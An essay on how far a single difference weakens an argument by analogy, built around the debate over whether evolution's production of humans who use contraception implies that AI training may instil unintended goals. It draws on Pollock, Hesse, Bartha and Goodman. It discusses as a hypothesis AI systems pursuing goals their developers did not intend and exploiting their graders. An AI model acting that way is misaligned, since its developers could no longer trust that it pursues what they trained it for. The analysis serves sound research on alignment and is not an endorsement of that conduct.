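# How far a single difference should weaken an argument by analogy about AI

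## Arguments by analogy about AI and what counts as a difference

An argument by analogy uses the similarities between a familiar case and a less familiar one to conclude that they are probably alike in a further respect. Such arguments are common in debates about artificial intelligence, partly because many of the systems in dispute do not exist yet. Writers compare AI with nuclear weapons, a human workforce, earlier inventions and, very often when discussing danger, human evolution. Opponents commonly respond by pointing out a difference.

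In a typical exchange, one person observes that natural selection shaped humans for a single result, leaving descendants, and that humans stopped pursuing that result once they were clever enough to invent contraception. This person concludes that an AI system trained towards some goal may likewise end up pursuing something else. A critic replies that developers train AI by gradient descent, which is not evolution.

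Nobody disputes the critic's statement, but its effect on the argument is not obvious. It may remove the only reason offered for the conclusion, leaving the listener where she started. It may give her a reason to expect the opposite, if gradient descent instils goals more reliably than evolution did. Or it may change nothing. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the pessimistic character Doomimir grants that the two processes differ but denies that the differences are relevant to the moral he draws. Deciding between these possibilities takes some knowledge of both processes and of how arguments by analogy work.

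### Natural selection and the training of AI models

Natural selection works on populations. Individuals differ in their genes, and the genes of those that leave more surviving offspring become more common in the next generation. Selection favours what biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Selection shapes brains only indirectly, by changing which genes are common. Genes guide the growth of a brain, which then learns during a single lifetime. The human genome is small. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a 2025 online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts it at three billion DNA bases, or around 750 megabytes, a lot of it repetitive.

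A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). Gradient descent sets these weights. A computer runs the model on a batch of examples, calculates how a slight change to each weight would have improved or worsened the output, shifts all the weights a little in the direction of improvement, and repeats. Language models are trained in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers turn that predictor into a usable assistant. They train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.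 Both stages use gradient descent, but the measure of success changes from predicting text to earning a high score, which developers call the reward.

### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* reduces arguments by analogy to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The source S and the target T are known to be alike in some ways.
2. Another feature, Q, is found in S.
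3. So T has Q as well, or a feature similar to Q.

In an argument by analogy, the source is the better-known case and the target is the case the conclusion is about. The conclusion may be false even when both premises are true. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they too had life. The similarities were real, but they supported his conclusion very weakly.

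The phrase "or a feature similar to Q" matters a good deal for AI. When someone argues from human contraception to language models, the similar feature is pursuing something other than what the shaping process selected for. The more loosely a speaker describes that feature, the harder it is for any particular difference to weaken the argument.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set arguments of this kind out in a table with one column for each case. The evolution argument looks like this:

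| | Evolution of humans (source) | Training of an AI model (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Selection changed genes according to outward results | Gradient descent changes weights according to outward results |
| Known similarity | The process produced a general intelligence | The process produces systems with increasingly general abilities |
| Known difference | Changes reached the brain only through a small genome | Changes reach every weight directly |
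| Known difference | Nobody chose the surroundings or the standard of success | Developers choose the training data and the reward |
| Unknown | Selection instilled drives that went along with leaving descendants, not the aim of leaving them | Whether training instils the developers' aim or only drives that go along with it |
| Feature Q | In new conditions, humans follow those drives and have fewer descendants | Inferred: in new conditions, the AI pursues something its developers did not train it to pursue |

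The labels for the rows go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) called the features that two objects share the positive analogy and the features that only one of them has the negative analogy. He also distinguished the total analogy, which complete knowledge would reveal, from the part known so far. Hesse used the term neutral analogy for features that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models*, are in fact either similarities or differences, though nobody yet knows which. Whether the target has feature Q is one of these unknowns, and the argument is an attempt to settle it from the rest of the table.

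Facts not yet known can strengthen or weaken an analogy. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* gives the example of heat, which flows from hot regions to cold ones much as a fluid would. Scientists of the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries therefore inferred that heat, like a fluid, was a substance whose total amount never changed. The analogy looked strong until Joule and others showed that heat converts into mechanical work and back.

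A difference (philosophers also say "disanalogy") is a feature that one of the two cases has and the other lacks. Some things that critics offer as differences don't fit this definition. Suppose the critic had said that AI systems, unlike humans, simply do what their developers train them to do. That would be a claim about the unknown row, not an entry in the negative analogy, and the critic would need evidence for it just as the other speaker does.

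People may also have already accounted for a difference. Yudkowsky and Soares use the evolution comparison themselves, and their supplement discusses at length the differences between gradient descent and natural selection, including the genome. Someone who has already allowed for the genome learns nothing when a critic mentions it, but a listener who had never considered it may have good reason to become less confident. According to the entry on analogy in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, when people line up two cases, the differences that tend to stand out are between things that occupy the same place in both, as genes and weights do here. How quickly a difference comes to mind is therefore poor evidence of its importance.

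### Why counting differences does not work

Counting rows is a poor way to score the table. David Hume seems to have held a similar view of analogy, since he says in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* that any departure from similarity between the cases reduces the evidence proportionately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a rule under which support for the conclusion rises with the number of similarities and falls with the number of differences, and rejects it because it supports far too much. The counterexample comes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, and the counting rule would absurdly treat this as at least slight support for the idea that congruent line segments do too.

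Counting differences raises a further problem for the critic's reply, because nothing about gradient descent and evolution determines how many differences there are between them. "Gradient descent is not evolution" can count as one difference, or it can be divided into twenty, such as the lack of sexual reproduction, death, generations and predators.

Hesse's table suggests a better approach, because one can read it in two directions. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) describes her distinction between horizontal relations, which are the similarities and differences between the columns, and vertical relations, which hold within a single column and are typically causal. Her simplest example compares the Earth with the Moon and asks whether there might be people on the Moon. Both are spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. The shared shape is almost no evidence that there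 are people on the Moon. The missing atmosphere is nearly enough by itself to rule them out, because of a vertical relation in the Earth column, the dependence of human life on air.

The same holds for evolution and AI. The vertical relation in the human column is roughly that selection acted on results, so any drive that reliably led to descendants in ancestral conditions was good enough. Conditions then changed, and those drives no longer reliably led to descendants. The mechanism is whatever produced the feature of interest in the source. "Gradient descent is not evolution" is a purely horizontal remark, and it bears on the conclusion only if gradient descent lacks something this mechanism needed. The dispute over this analogy centres on whether the mechanism needed a small genome.

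### Two strengths of conclusion

The first speaker said that a trained AI "may" do likewise, which could mean at least two things. One is that there is enough reason to investigate the possibility. Another is that the conclusion has some probability *p*, say 60 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the modal and probabilistic conceptions of plausibility, and advises keeping them apart because nobody has a satisfactory way of translating one into the other.

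A case from pharmacology illustrates the modest claim. In 1934 Schaumann was testing how synthetic compounds chemically similar to morphine affected spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might share morphine's narcotic effects as well, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans showed that it was an effective painkiller. The fact that meperidine is not morphine would have been no reason to cancel those tests.

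A single difference usually weakens a claim about how probable something is more than a claim that it deserves investigation. To take invented numbers, suppose the first speaker holds that AI systems will pursue unintended goals with probability 0.6, and the critic's difference, properly weighed, lowers the figure to 0.3. The claim of 0.6 is now wrong, but the matter still deserves investigation, and probably would even at 0.1 if the stakes were high enough. This may also be why readers disagreed about Reid's argument for life on other planets. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found it suggestive because its conclusion was so weak, while John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because we know so little about which properties matter.

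However, a single critical difference can defeat even the modest claim under Bartha's theory of analogy, which Norton summarises as a two-stage test. An argument passes the first stage only if its similarities are relevant to the relation found in the source and none of its differences is critical. The second stage grades the arguments that pass by the strength of that relation, the extent of the similarity and the presence of other analogies. A critical difference therefore stops an argument before it is graded, as the Moon's lack of an atmosphere stops the argument that people live there. Any other difference leaves the modest conclusion standing and at most lowers the grade.

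If the evolution comparison shows only that unintended goals are worth investigating, it supports research into them but does not by itself support a forecast that they will appear. A speaker who uses it to make that forecast needs a further argument.

### Analogies that only illustrate

Some comparisons illustrate an idea without arguing for a conclusion. A teacher who describes gradient descent as walking downhill in fog is not using facts about hills to predict how neural networks behave, so a student who objects that networks have no physical slopes has missed the point. A difference can make the illustration misleading, and then the teacher should find another, but it cannot weaken an argument the teacher has not made.

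In AI debates, people confuse the two uses. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, complains that people consistently mistake analogies for arguments, that speakers often intend them as arguments, and that this gives the false impression that a specific, credible model of AI exists. He distinguishes using an analogy to explain a concept, to evoke a picture, and to offer an example from a reference class (a set of past cases similar enough to yield a base rate). He considers only the last a way of arguing, and a weak one until someone has looked for all the relevant cases, not just the convenient ones.

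Barnett's best example concerns the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison of training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when small but can tear your face off when grown. He asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. Choosing between these animals takes evidence about AI that neither comparison provides. Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee and human evolution both convey the logical possibility of an AI with harmful aims, but he denies that either makes such an AI plausible. He concedes less than it may seem, since calling something "worth taking seriously" already implies that it is more than merely possible.

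Some speakers who mention chimpanzees or evolution have other grounds for what they believe, so Barnett's complaint does not show that all of them are arguing badly. But critics face a difficulty, because a speaker can call the comparison an illustration whenever someone names a difference and then go back to relying on it. A fair test is whether the speaker would be just as confident if the comparison had never come up. If so, the critic should address the other grounds instead of the comparison. If the speaker would be less confident, the comparison was serving as evidence, and its differences from AI count against it in the ordinary way.

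## How a difference can defeat, weaken or reverse an argument

In debate, people often confuse removing the reason for a conclusion with giving a reason to think it false, because both weaken the speaker's position. The philosopher John Pollock maintained this distinction for some thirty years, first in the theory of knowledge and later in the design of OSCAR, an artificial reasoner that withdraws conclusions when new information counts against them.

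### Undercutting and rebutting

Most reasons people have for their beliefs support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so further information can cancel that support. Such information is called a defeater. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater removes the evidence's support for the conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion.

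Pollock's usual example is an object that looks red, which is a reason to think that it is red. Suppose you then learn that it is lit by red lights, which can make things look red when they are not. You should stop inferring the colour from the look, but you have no new reason to think the object is white or green. As Pollock (2001) points out in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, red objects look red in red light too. If someone who saw the object in daylight had told you it was white, you would have had a rebutting defeater.

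Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* describes a pollster who asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texas voters how they will vote. When 87 per cent answer Republican, she infers that roughly 87 per cent of Texans will vote that way. She then comes to believe that the respondents chose their answers by tossing a coin. Her poll no longer gives her any evidence about the election, but she has no reason to think her estimate is wrong, and a properly conducted poll could still confirm it.

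In Pollock's treatment of statistical inference, a new fact undercuts an inference only if it changes the relevant proportion. If most birds fly, then Tweety's being a bird is a reason to think that Tweety flies. Learning that Tweety is a penguin undercuts this, because the proportion of fliers is different among penguins than among birds in general. Hatching on a Tuesday also distinguishes Tweety from most birds, but learning of it has no effect, because birds that hatch on Tuesdays fly as often as the rest.

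According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, recent work on defeasible reasoning usually leaves out analogies, and the formal study of reasoning by analogy is still rudimentary. Even so, Pollock's two terms apply fairly easily to analogies, such as the comparison with evolution that concludes a trained AI may pursue unintended goals.

One critic replies that AI training lacks this mechanism. She argues that selection gave humans rough drives only because it had to work through a small genome, and that gradient descent has no such limit. If she is right, this difference undercuts the argument, because the human case is no longer a reason to expect unintended goals in AI. But AI systems might still acquire such goals for another reason, perhaps because graders reward answers that merely look good.

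Another critic replies that developers can prevent this result by putting a model in unfamiliar conditions, looking for drives they did not want and training them away, which natural selection never did. If he is right, he has rebutted the conclusion by giving a reason to think it false, and he can still accept the whole account of human evolution.

Both critics could begin with the words "gradient descent is not evolution", so a listener can't tell from those words alone which reply they have heard. One way to tell is to imagine that nobody had ever brought up evolution. The point about testing would still count against unintended goals, whatever grounds people had for expecting them, but the point about the genome would have almost no purpose.

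Some replies deny a premise instead of attacking the conclusion or the link to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of Mark, who believes his computer has a hardware fault because his wife tells him that Peter, an expert, said so. He then learns that it was John who said it, and that John knows little about computers. Expert opinion is still as good a guide as before, but Mark doesn't have an expert's opinion. Similarly, someone might deny that humans in modern conditions neglect their genetic interests. That disputes a claim about the source of the analogy without naming a difference between the source and the target. The effect resembles undercutting, because the listener loses a reason for the conclusion and gains none against it.

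### Four replies to an analogy

Shelley's *Analogy Counterarguments* (2004) divides the replies into false analogy, misanalogy, disanalogy and counteranalogy, and classifies them by orientation and effect. Pollock's distinction is a convenient way to describe the effect. The evolution comparison can illustrate all four kinds of reply, taking their names in the ordinary senses.

A critic who calls the comparison a false analogy believes the resemblance is too shallow to support anything. She might say that evolution and gradient descent both make changes according to results, but so does a thermostat. This objection undercuts the argument completely. A critic who offers a disanalogy grants that the cases are alike in some important respect but names a relevant difference, such as gradient descent's lack of a genome. This often undercuts the argument only in part, because the mechanism may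 not depend entirely on the missing feature.

In a misanalogy, the speaker pairs the wrong things. A critic might argue that gradient descent should be compared to learning during a single human life, because both alter a network directly, and that evolution is more like the developers' choice of network design. The effect of this reply depends on what the corrected comparison supports. If children mostly take on the values that their upbringing rewards, the corrected comparison gives reason to expect that training will work as intended, so the reply rebuts the original argument's conclusion as well as undercutting the argument.

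A counteranalogy introduces a different source with a different outcome. For example, dog breeders selected animals by results over many generations and mostly obtained the temperaments they wanted. Citing this rebuts the conclusion of the evolution comparison without criticising the comparison itself, and the listener must now weigh the two analogies against each other.

Pollock gives the example of two friends whom you consider equally reliable. Smith tells you it is raining, and Jones tells you it is a fine sunny day. If you have no other evidence, you should believe neither, and it would be irrational to pick one at random. Pollock treats the question of what to do separately. Someone who cannot choose between two equally good picnic sites may as well pick either. A doctor whose evidence favours two diseases equally should not pick one to treat if treating the wrong one would make the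 patient much worse. Similarly, a listener faced with two equally strong but opposing analogies about AI should believe neither conclusion, but her decision may still depend on how bad each mistake would be.

### Putting numbers on the effect

A defeater can weaken an argument without destroying it. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, counts a partial loss of support as defeat, as well as a complete one. Pollock (2001) accepted that a defeater too weak to defeat an inference can still reduce the strength of its conclusion, and that several defeaters that fail individually may occasionally succeed together.

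A short formula helps to keep track of partial effects. It is an application of elementary probability to arguments by analogy and comes from none of the authors above. (Pollock treats an argument as only as strong as its weakest link and does not multiply probabilities.) The formula has three inputs:

- *r*, the carry-over probability, is how likely it is that the source's mechanism also operates in the target.
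- *s* is how likely the conclusion is if the mechanism does operate in the target.
- *b*, the baseline, is how likely the conclusion is if the mechanism does not operate in the target.

The mechanism either operates in the target or it does not, so the two possibilities together give

P(conclusion) = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Suppose a listener thinks it 60 per cent likely that whatever gave humans their unintended drives also operates in AI training. If it does, she puts the chance of unintended goals at 80 per cent, and if it does not, at 20 per cent. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. These numbers and the changes to them in the table are invented.

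| What the listener learns | *r* | *s* | *b* | P(conclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| The mechanism is half as likely to carry over | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| The mechanism is absent | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| The mechanism is absent, and other routes to the conclusion are less likely too | 0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The mechanism works more strongly in the target | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
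| The mechanism operates but tends to produce the opposite result | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

A complete undercutter sets *r* to zero and leaves the listener at her baseline, here a 0.2 probability of unintended goals. That low figure comes from her view of everything else that might produce such goals, and the critic has added nothing to that view. An onlooker could still easily think the critic had shown that unintended goals are unlikely.

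A complete undercutter lowers the estimate by *r* × (*s* − *b*), which is 0.36 in the example. The drop therefore depends on how far the baseline lies from the earlier estimate. Suppose another listener accepts the same *r* and *s* but has a baseline of 0.5 because she has seen trained systems exploit their graders. Her estimate falls only from 0.68 to 0.5. For a listener with no other grounds for concern and a baseline of 0.02, the estimate falls from about 0.49 to 0.02. The two can reasonably disagree about how much the same point weakened the argument.

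If *s* equals *b*, the value of *r* does not matter. The analogy never supported the conclusion, so a difference has no support to remove. The logical empiricists, an influential group of twentieth-century philosophers of science, thought that a hypothesis is no more acceptable because an analogy suggested it. Scientists do not generally act as though this were true, since they attack one another's hypotheses by attacking the analogies behind them.

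Rebutting defeaters mostly change *s* and *b*. For example, if developers can find unwanted drives and train them away, unintended goals become less likely wherever they come from. Suppose the first listener accepts this point and lowers *s* from 0.8 to 0.3 and *b* from 0.2 to 0.05, but leaves *r* at 0.6. She then arrives at 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, the same figure that a complete undercutter gave her. But if someone then discovered a new mechanism by which training might instil unintended goals, her baseline could rise a long way after the undercutter and should rise less after the rebuttal, because testing would presumably catch many of those goals too.

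The last two rows of the table show that a difference can also strengthen or reverse an argument. If it raises *s*, the conclusion becomes more probable. If it reverses the argument, the similarity between the cases counts against the conclusion. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has described the same range of effects for reasons to act. In his account, some facts intensify a reason, others weaken it, and some disable it. A fact may even reverse a reason. For example, the fact that an action would give people pleasure normally counts in its favour, but not if they would be enjoying the suffering of others.

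A difference would reverse the argument from evolution if, for example, the drives that score best in training were usually the ones the developers intended. The speaker would still be right that training, like selection, instils whatever gets results, but the more certain she was of this, the less she should expect unintended goals. In the table, the conclusion falls to 0.14, below the baseline, so the comparison with evolution would weaken her case.

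### When an argument fails and its conclusion does not

Inferring that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is bad is a mistake known as the argument from fallacy, or the fallacy fallacy. For example, someone might argue that all cats are animals and Ginger is an animal, so Ginger is a cat. That argument is bad, but Ginger may still be a cat.

In terms of the formula, the critic has mistakenly set *b* to zero without saying so. The critic shows that evolution's mechanism is absent, and the audience concludes that AI systems will do what their developers intend. This follows only if that mechanism is the only way unintended goals could arise, which is a substantial claim about machine learning that the comparison between genomes and weights does not support.

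Defenders of the original argument can make the same mistake in the other direction. Showing that a critic has overreached in this way returns the discussion to the baseline, but it does not show that AI systems will acquire unintended goals. To get back above the baseline, the defender has to defeat the critic's defeater, as in an example from the literature on knowledge. You see a man who looks like Tom Grabit hide a library book under his coat, and you conclude that Tom stole it. His mother testifies that Tom was abroad that day and that his identical twin, John, was at the library. You should now doubt your conclusion. If you then discover that Mrs Grabit is a compulsive liar and that there is no twin, you may again believe that Tom is the thief. In the same way, evidence that a far larger genome would still have left humans with rough drives would answer the critic who appeals to the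 genome. The first listener's *r* would return to 0.6 and her probability to 0.56, but no higher.

The failure of an argument can sometimes be modest evidence against its conclusion. If capable people have searched for a long time for a good argument and the best they can offer is a poor one, a listener may reasonably suspect that no good one exists. Her evidence is the long search, so one weak argument from a single speaker would not justify the same suspicion.

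Assigning a conclusion a low probability, even with good reason, is different from believing that it is false. Pollock illustrates this with a lottery ticket that costs one dollar, has one chance in a million of winning and pays a billion dollars. Buying it is clearly rational. But anyone who believed that the ticket would lose would have no reason to buy it, however large the prize, so Pollock concludes that the belief cannot be justified if the lottery is fair. Likewise, a listener who ends at 0.05 in the table is not justified, on that probability alone, in believing that the conclusion is false.

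### Whether the two kinds separate cleanly

A single remark can both undercut and rebut an argument, as McGrath acknowledges. Mrs Grabit's story did, since Tom's being abroad would mean that he was not the thief, while the existence of a twin would mean that the thief's looks prove nothing. Shelley (1999), in *Reasoning by multiple analogies*, discusses a political case. After the 1996 school shooting in Dunblane, Scotland, Prince Philip argued against a ban on handguns by asking whether people would ban cricket bats if a cricketer battered a lot of people to death with one. Alison Crozier, whose daughter died in the shooting, answered that golf clubs are for sport and enjoyment, whereas "Guns are made to kill." Banning bats seems absurd largely because they have a harmless everyday use, so her answer undercuts the Prince's comparison. It is also a reason in itself to ban handguns. Asking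 how far she undercut his argument and how far she rebutted it is therefore more useful than asking which she did.

Showing that the mechanism is absent can do slightly more than cancel the evidence from evolution. Before anyone mentioned evolution, the listener might already have given some small probability, say 0.1, to a mechanism of this kind operating in training. Her probability for unintended goals would then have been 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. If a critic shows only that the human case is no guide to AI, she returns to 0.26. If she learns that the mechanism is definitely absent, she drops to 0.2, because ruling out one way the conclusion could be true is a weak reason to think it false. The red light in Pollock's example only cancels evidence, so "the mechanism is absent" is not quite a pure undercutter. Still, the extra 0.06 is minor compared with the fall from 0.56 to 0.26.

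Sturgeon goes further and argues that undercutting works quite differently from rebutting, because it depends on what people believe about the sources of their own beliefs. His example is a milk taster who thinks she judges milk by taste alone, though like other tasters she relies more on smell. Someone she trusts tells her that she is having random hallucinations of smell. By Pollock's definition, this should undercut her belief that the milk is fine. But Sturgeon thinks she may rationally go on believing it, since as far as she knows, smell had nothing to do with her judgement.

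McGrath replies that Sturgeon has identified a third kind of defeat, which he calls higher-order defeat. This is a reason to think that one's belief has an unreliable basis, whatever its basis really is. He concedes that Pollock's account is in trouble for beliefs that people do not infer from anything, such as those that come straight from the senses. For inferred beliefs, he holds that undercutting works roughly as Pollock described and does not require people to have any view about what their beliefs are based on. An argument by analogy is an inference, so on McGrath's view a speaker whose confidence really does rest on the evolution comparison loses support when a critic undercuts that comparison, even if she sincerely believes that she was relying on something else.

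## Which differences matter, and who has to show it

A difference lowers the carry-over probability only if the source's mechanism depends on it. A listener therefore needs a way to tell which differences matter, and both sides need to know who has to find out. The simplest rule would avoid this work by treating every difference as weakening the argument a little, so that a long list of differences weakens it a lot.

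### Why a longer list is not a better objection

In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine and so probably had a designer. Philo, the book's sceptic, replies that whenever the cases differ, even slightly, "you diminish proportionably the evidence". If we have seen blood circulate in some people, he says, we do not doubt that it circulates in others. If we have seen it circulate in frogs and fishes, we may strongly presume that it circulates in people. The inference from blood circulating in animals to sap circulating in plants is much weaker, and Philo says that those who drew it hastily turned out to be mistaken.

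His ranking is sensible, but proportion does not explain it. Frogs differ from people in many ways. They breathe partly through their skin, begin life as tadpoles and have hearts with three chambers instead of four. These differences don't spoil the inference, because a frog's heart still pumps blood round the body and receives it back. Plants have no heart. Sap rises mostly because water evaporates from the leaves, and most of that water never comes back down. This one fact is a better reason to reject the inference for plants than a long list of ways in which oaks differ from dogs.

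Philo's rule would also defeat arguments that he accepts. Suppose each difference reduced the carry-over probability by only one per cent of its current value. A hundred differences would then reduce a probability of 0.6 to about 0.22. It would be easy to list five hundred differences between frogs and people, and those would reduce it to about 0.004.

Comparing the number of differences with the number of similarities does not rescue the rule, because any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman makes this point in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), the French translation of his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. Satosi Watanabe had derived much the same result in 1969. It is known as the ugly duckling theorem because, by this count, a duckling resembles a swan just as much as two swans resemble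 each other.

The proof starts with three kinds of thing, say natural selection, AI training and the firing of pottery. Two predicates count as the same if they apply to the same kinds. A predicate either applies to a kind or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible predicates, and it is easy to find an example of each.

| Predicate | Natural selection | AI training | Firing pottery |
|---|---|---|---|
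| Takes time | yes | yes | yes |
| Changes something step by step according to results | yes | yes | no |
| Was going on before 1900 | yes | no | yes |
| People do it on purpose | no | yes | yes |
| Works through genes | yes | no | no |
| Runs on computer chips | no | yes | no |
| Needs a kiln | no | no | yes |
| Is a prime number | no | no | no |

Natural selection and AI training share two predicates, "takes time" and "changes something step by step according to results". Four predicates tell them apart, and the remaining two apply to neither. Natural selection and pottery also share two, and four tell them apart as well. So do AI training and pottery. Adding more kinds does not help, because with *n* kinds every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates and differs on twice that number. (Goodman leaves out the predicate that applies to nothing, so he would count seven here instead of eight, but the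 number that any pair shares is the same.)

Some of these rows are silly, since nobody would compare the three processes by asking what was going on before 1900. But whoever removes the silly rows, or gives the others different weights, is deciding how alike the processes are. Goodman considers weighting properties by their importance, but argues that importance changes with the context and with people's interests. He imagines three glasses, the first holding water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water dyed bright red with vegetable dye. The first two seem the most alike because both liquids are colourless, but to a thirsty person the first and third are more alike because both are water.

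Judging by overall resemblance often works well enough in everyday life. People know to run from an animal that looks like a tiger without a theory of which similarities matter, because humans have had a very long time to learn which features of large animals to notice. They have had no such practice with neural network training, so an impression that it is "really quite like" or "nothing like" evolution deserves little trust.

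Considering only structural resemblances does not solve the problem either, since Achinstein's swans and line segments match perfectly in structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from his example that some similarities and some differences should have no effect on how likely we judge the conclusion to be.

### From essential differences to critical ones

English law shows how courts decide which differences between cases matter. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a woman who became ill because there was a dead snail in her bottle of ginger beer. It reasoned that the manufacturer could foresee the harm and that the consumer could not examine the product first. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. But when a defective crane injured a workman, another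 court refused to apply it, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

The courts grouped the lift with the bottle of ginger beer, even though a lift is far more like a crane. They did so because they had first stated why the manufacturer was liable and then looked for the features that reason depended on. One of those features was the opportunity to inspect.

Hesse tried to state a general test of this kind for science. She required an analogy to include observable similarities, and causal relations in the source that might also hold in the target. Her third requirement, the no-essential-difference condition, is that no one has shown that the target lacks the essential properties and causal relations of the source. She did not define "essential", but suggested that a property is essential if it has a close causal relation to the known similarities. The comparison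 of heat with a fluid fails this test because heat is not conserved, and conservation of the fluid was central to the theory of fluid flow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hesse's condition applies to a pair of things regardless of what is being inferred from the comparison. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways that could count as essential, yet some inferences from one to the other are excellent. The inference also matters when comparing evolution with AI training. Natural selection needs a whole generation for each round of changes, which defeats the inference that training a capable AI must take millions of years but is irrelevant if we infer only that a process without foresight can produce general intelligence.

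Bartha's articulation model deals with the objection by requiring the person offering the analogy to first state the connection between the known features of the source and the feature of interest. That connection may be a causal relation, a mathematical proof or a statistical regularity. The features that play an essential part in it are the critical factors. At least one of these factors must be known to have a counterpart in the target (Bartha 2020, *Norton's material theory of analogy*). If the target is known to lack a critical factor, that is a critical difference, and it stops the argument.

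His example from geometry shows how this sorts the differences. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, and the question is whether the cube likewise has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have a given total length. If a rectangle's sides *x* and *y* add up to a constant *c*, its area is *x*(*c* − *x*), which by calculus is greatest when *x* = *c*/2, so that the sides are equal. The critical factors in this proof are the formulas for area and perimeter, the fixed perimeter and the theorem from calculus. A box has a similar formula for its volume, a fixed total length and a similar theorem for functions of two variables. The most obvious difference is the box's third dimension, but nothing in the proof depends on there being only two.

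The same procedure applies to the evolution comparison. Suppose its defender says the mechanism has three parts: a process kept whatever drives got results, several different sets of drives would have done equally well in the original conditions, and the conditions later changed. AI training involves no sexual reproduction, but that difference affects none of the three parts. Developers can keep training a model after conditions change, which bears on the third part. AI models also have no genome, which matters if rough drives did as well as an accurate aim because the genome was small. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that was the reason.

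A speaker can try to evade objections by stating the mechanism so vaguely that no difference could affect it. "Complicated processes have surprising results" surely carries over from evolution to AI training, so *r* is close to 1. But such a vague mechanism barely raises the probability of unintended goals. If *s* is 0.25 and the baseline is 0.2, the analogy can add at most 0.05, even if *r* is 1.

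### Testing one difference at a time

When a critic finds a difference that may be critical, the obvious way to check is to change only that feature and see what happens. Moral philosophers have long used a version of this method. James Rachels described two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in meaning to do the same, but sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Most readers think Jones behaved no better than Smith. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die is not morally important in itself.

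In *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that this conclusion relies on an unstated assumption that each factor adds a fixed amount to the moral value of an act, whatever the other factors are. Factors might instead combine in another way, such as by multiplying, in which case a factor that makes no difference between two would-be murderers could still make a large difference between two people with innocent motives. One pair of cases therefore cannot show that a factor always matters or that it never does.

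Kagan was writing about ethics, but causes interact too. In a deliberately simple model, the probability that an AI system does something its developers did not intend is the probability that its drives differ from the intended aim, multiplied by the probability that its circumstances make that difference affect its behaviour. Suppose that one training method gives a 0.1 probability of faulty drives and another gives 0.5. A researcher who compares the methods only in training conditions, where the second probability is zero, will see no unintended behaviour from either and may conclude that the difference between the methods is unimportant. In new conditions, where the second probability is 0.8, the probability of unintended behaviour is 0.08 for the first method and 0.40 for the other.

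This limits what either side can prove with a simple experiment. A critic might show that squeezing a small simulated brain through a tiny genome changes which drives it acquires. A defender might run the same simulation with different settings and find no effect. Either result is evidence, but the critic and the defender would each also have to explain why the simulation resembles AI training in the features that interact with the genome. Philo's rule, at least taken literally, has a similar weakness, because under it a difference weakens an analogy by the same amount whatever else is true of the two cases.

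### The steps of the argument

Textbooks on argumentation often list questions to ask about any analogy. The list that Macagno, Walton and Tindale start from in *Analogical Arguments* includes whether there are important differences between the cases but, as they point out, does not explain which differences are important. They also describe how an analogy can shift work onto the listener. Socrates argued that choosing public officials by lot is like choosing a ship's steersman by lot, and left his listeners to infer his reason, that both jobs need skill. A listener who disagrees has to work out the missing premise before she can attack it, and the speaker can then claim to have meant something else.

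A fair division of the work would go in this order:

1. The proponent states what produced the feature of interest in the source and gives some reason to think the same could happen in the target.
2. The critic names a difference and explains which part of that mechanism depends on it.
3. The proponent answers. She can deny that the difference exists, show that the mechanism works without the missing feature, point to something in the target that does the same job, or accept the point and claim less.

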